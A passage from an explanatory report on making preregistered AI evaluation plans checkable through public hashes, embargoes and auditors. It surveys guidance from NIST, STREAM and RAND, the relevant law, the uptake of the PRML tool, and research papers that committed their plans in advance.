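| Cost | Very low, unless the developer has to replace tasks that leak into training data | Very low | Days or weeks of skilled work | Minutes, plus safe storage of the file and nonce |
| What an outsider can check | The whole plan, from the first day | The whole plan, once the embargo ends | Whatever the auditor or regulator publishes | Nothing until the opening, then the whole plan |

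Publishing is best for any part of a plan that would do no harm if public. In a developer's own plan, those parts include the thresholds, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the action that follows a high score. A specialist who reads that each attempt lasts ten minutes can object while there is still time to change it. Publishing also lets everyone see a narrow miss. According to *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, an earlier study in the same project formally failed because its median accuracy on one measure was 0.6988 and the preregistered minimum was 0.70. Without a plan on file, the researcher could have called 0.6988 a success without anyone knowing.

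An embargoed plan has an advantage over a hash because it can become public without any action by the developer. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a registration closed for up to four years and then makes it public. A developer that publishes a hash can refuse to release the plan, or lose the file. An embargo works well for a plan whose tasks only need to stay out of training data for a while. It works much less well for dangerous tasks, because a general academic archive is a poor place to keep working cyberattacks.

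Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information can't produce enough trust by itself, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to define the criteria themselves instead of just approving the ones a company has picked. Unlike a hash, an auditor can do this, and with enough access can also read the tasks, interview the engineers and see how the company divided its computing power.

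How far an auditor's word can be trusted depends on what the company let the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and the first level is the best that current practice achieves. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

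The work also takes time. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, estimates in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its lightest, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tests can take several weeks. Reading a plan would take less time than running the tests, but an auditor needs the same kind of expert to do it well.

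A public hash is most useful when no single auditor or regulator is acceptable to everyone. A rival company, a foreign government and a member of the public who distrusts both the developer and its auditor can all check the plan against the hash, years later, without asking permission.

### Adding a hash to a confidential plan

The developer can both give the plan to the assurance firm and publish its hash the same day. The firm's report can then include the hash of the document it reviewed. If the developer later publishes the plan, readers can use the hash to confirm that the firm reviewed that version and not an earlier or weaker one.

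The hash also helps when several organisations receive the plan in confidence. Without it, the developer could send the auditor a plan with a 50% threshold and the regulator one with 60%, and neither would know unless they compared copies. Each can use the nonce to check its own copy against the public hash.

A hash can also protect the firm. Suppose the model scores 52% and the developer, which is paying for the assessment, asks the firm to say the threshold was 55% all along. If the hash is public, the firm can refuse because anyone who later sees the original plan will catch the change. Brundage and colleagues worry about this kind of pressure. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

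The assurance firm still has a good point, because its readers already rely on it to judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether the transcripts are genuine. Readers who trust it about those things have little reason to doubt it about the date of a document. The hash gives them only one less thing to take on trust, out of many. That is still worthwhile, because changing one number in a plan is much easier than fabricating 100 transcripts.

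The benefit also depends on somebody eventually seeing the plan. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a language model tuned for longevity research, gives hashes for files in a private repository. The researchers say they will never release the files from the 31 replication and test runs, which contain test questions and the model's answers. Outsiders can't check the hashes of those files, but an editor or auditor given access in confidence could, which may be a good enough reason to publish the hashes.

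Even while the file stays closed, a hash can show whether two results came from the same set of tasks. Scale AI has tested roughly 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with a US government centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale withholds the data so that models haven't seen it. If Scale published the hash of the question file with each score, always using the same nonce, a change in the hash would show readers that the questions had changed between models. This would work only if Scale computed the hash from the file it actually used.

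### Who recommends preregistration

Several groups now recommend preregistering AI evaluations. Most of their recommendations leave the developer free to file the plan in confidence.

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. Öztürk says it explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. According to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on the draft, the first two practices are to define clear objectives and then select benchmarks that meet them. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guidance as voluntary and sets a 31 March deadline for comments. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version.

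NIST has also started on a kind of test that more closely resembles a medical trial. It announced its second draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The draft concerns how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so someone can still propose committed plans.

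According to Öztürk, Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistering evaluation protocols before results are known. Their paper has 48 authors and states that being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed with advice from 23 experts. Under the standard, a report should give its falsification conditions, meaning the results that would have shown its conclusion to be wrong, and "state whether pre-registered". A developer can meet the second requirement by writing "yes", which leaves the reader with only the developer's word. Where details are too dangerous to publish, the developer should file them in confidence with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that party, which readers then have to trust.

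McCaslin and colleagues also cite a 2025 checklist by Patricia Paskov and others that includes preregistering the analysis. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a report from the US research organisation RAND on randomised trials of how much AI helps people. One solution they document is versioned evaluation infrastructure, which means recording which version of the tasks and software produced each result. Researchers need such records to compare a finished trial with its plan.

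In a post from before February 2025, UK AISI described a longer-term ambition to "define in advance which evaluation results we would consider above the threshold". It said the post wasn't meant to provide robust recommendations.

These groups overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including Paskov, Anka Reuel of *Evaluation Cards*, and Rishi Bommasani and Chris Painter of STREAM. The groups may still be right, but they are partly one community repeating its own advice.

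Öztürk has good reason to look for people who want hashes, but only one recommendation in his survey mentions them, the half-line in *Evaluation Cards*. STREAM's checklist has no item on hashes or timestamps.

### What the law requires

Current law comes closer to requiring developers to state their thresholds in advance than to requiring them to state their evaluation plans. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describe their risk tiers in a framework they share with the EU's AI Office, and they report to the Office on each model before releasing it.

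None of the three appears to require a developer to publish a hash, or to decide a test's tasks, number of attempts and scoring before running it. A developer could promise in its framework to add protections if a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, then decide after testing that "substantial" means solving 50 of 100 tasks with one attempt at each.

California lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years. With almost no extra work, a developer could publish a hash of the full document alongside the redacted one. An official who demanded the original three years later could then tell whether it had changed.

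### PRML's uptake

No leading AI developer is known to publish hashes of its evaluation plans. Öztürk names none among PRML's users and estimates that adoption of any layer that makes preregistration checkable is close to zero.

Öztürk has done a lot to make PRML easy to adopt. It has adapters for five widely used tools, including Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. The institute lists the Inspect adapter in its catalogue of extensions, but that isn't evidence that anyone uses it. By 29 August 2026 the project had received no outside funding. Öztürk was discussing two pilots priced between €3,000 and €7,500, but had not finalized a paid pilot.

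Öztürk has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 for somebody to require a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, pay for work that uses PRML, or build it into an existing testing framework as an option. If nobody does, he will stop spending money on development and only maintain PRML. He also planned to review progress on 1 December 2026, without making a decision that day.

The test itself has changed. The funding page originally gave 1 December as the deadline, and the only way to pass was for a testing framework to adopt PRML. The new version allows two more months and two more ways to pass. Öztürk announced the changes in a dated correction, saying that they were already in an internal record and the page was out of date. This is probably true, but he gives no hash or timestamp for the record, so readers have to take his word for it, which is a small example of the problem PRML is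 meant to solve.

Öztürk has also tried to measure how much such a tool is needed. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme that pairs companies with testers, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. He read all 29 case studies from its 2025 and 2026 rounds and judged that a reader could work out the decision rule in three of them. Only one gave an explicit numerical threshold.

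This is Öztürk's own count, nobody else appears to have repeated it, and he benefits if the number is low. He has published his judgement on each of the 29 documents, so someone could check them. The count also concerns a more basic failure than changing a threshold late. In 26 cases, by his reading, the report contained no rule that a reader could compare with a plan, hashed or not. An auditor who required the report to state the rule would fix that without cryptography.

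### Research papers with hashed plans

Most of the people who hash their plans are researchers, and their papers show what the practice looks like when nobody supervises it.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of hash commitments to an evaluation plan. In the project, an AI agent wrote new abilities, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers, directly into the weights of small language models. Before the first session of each stage, Rivadeneira Quintero hashed the test sets, the hypotheses, the decision rules, and the sentence that would report each possible outcome. Before gathering the final results, he recorded a hash of the whole project in the Bitcoin blockchain and waited for the block containing it, so that outsiders can confirm that the record came before the results.

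The plan still needed amendments, numbered up to 30 for the second stage. Two came after the computation they were supposed to govern, though before anyone had read its output. In one case, a run crashed for lack of memory. Rivadeneira Quintero moved it to a larger machine at 06:55 and hashed the amendment allowing the move at 07:19. In the other, two machines had processed the same test items by mistake, and he committed the rule for choosing between the duplicates together with its first use.

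Neither looks like an attempt to improve the results. An earlier amendment left more room for bias. It reclassified the first official round of one task, which had ten sessions, as development work that wouldn't count. This happened before the final test, but the agent could request validation scores during its sessions, so there may already have been signs of how well the round had gone. The record doesn't show whether the decision was fair, but it does let readers know about the ten sessions, which the paper lists in an appendix.

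One of these papers comes from a company, and companies have more to gain from a convenient result. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, tested AI systems on 128 office tasks for the software firm Iterate.ai, under a hashed plan. In July they ran the same model through two hosting services, and it scored 26.12 on one and 62.25 on the other. They later found that the first service rejected requests with more than four images, although the tasks could need 13, and that the second cut off long answers. They did not finish their full check for such limits until 13 August, after both runs, and they label the two findings retrospective.

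The label matters because a check added late can be used to dismiss a score. Here the explanation seems sound, and Stenstrom and colleagues kept both scores in the paper. But a developer that disliked a high cyberattack score could claim afterwards that the run hadn't met its technical requirements. If the committed plan included those requirements, the developer couldn't add a new one without listing it as a deviation. Stenstrom and colleagues keep their tasks sealed, so readers can't judge for themselves how much the limits mattered.

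Other papers get the cryptography slightly wrong. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has a commendable table of its plans, including one that the researchers never ran, but for most of them it prints only the first 8 or 16 characters of the hash. Eight characters are far too few. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second could make trivial changes to the spacing in two different plans until their hashes began with the same eight characters, which would take a fraction of a second. Finding a new plan to match eight characters that were already published would take a little over an hour. With 16 characters, matching a published hash would take more than 500,000 years, but preparing two matching plans in advance would take only about an hour and a half. Nobody has suggested that the researchers did this, and printing all 64 characters would have ruled it out.

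*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* stores each plan's hash at the top of the plan itself. Its automatic check catches accidental edits, but anyone who can change the plan can also change the hash. The hashes printed in the paper are better protection, but they date only from its publication. The *LuthorSQL* researchers filled in a blank in one of their registered files after hashing it, so the file no longer matches its hash, and a reader needs the first saved version to check the hash.

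Panossian avoided this mistake by leaving the plan unchanged, even where it was no longer true. The committed file includes statements that it contains only an introduction and methods, that it has no results, and that the study's status is "Pre-execution". All three were false by the time the study was finished, but he reprinted them unaltered, listed them as false, and gave readers the commands for checking the file's hash and its length of 101,629 bytes.
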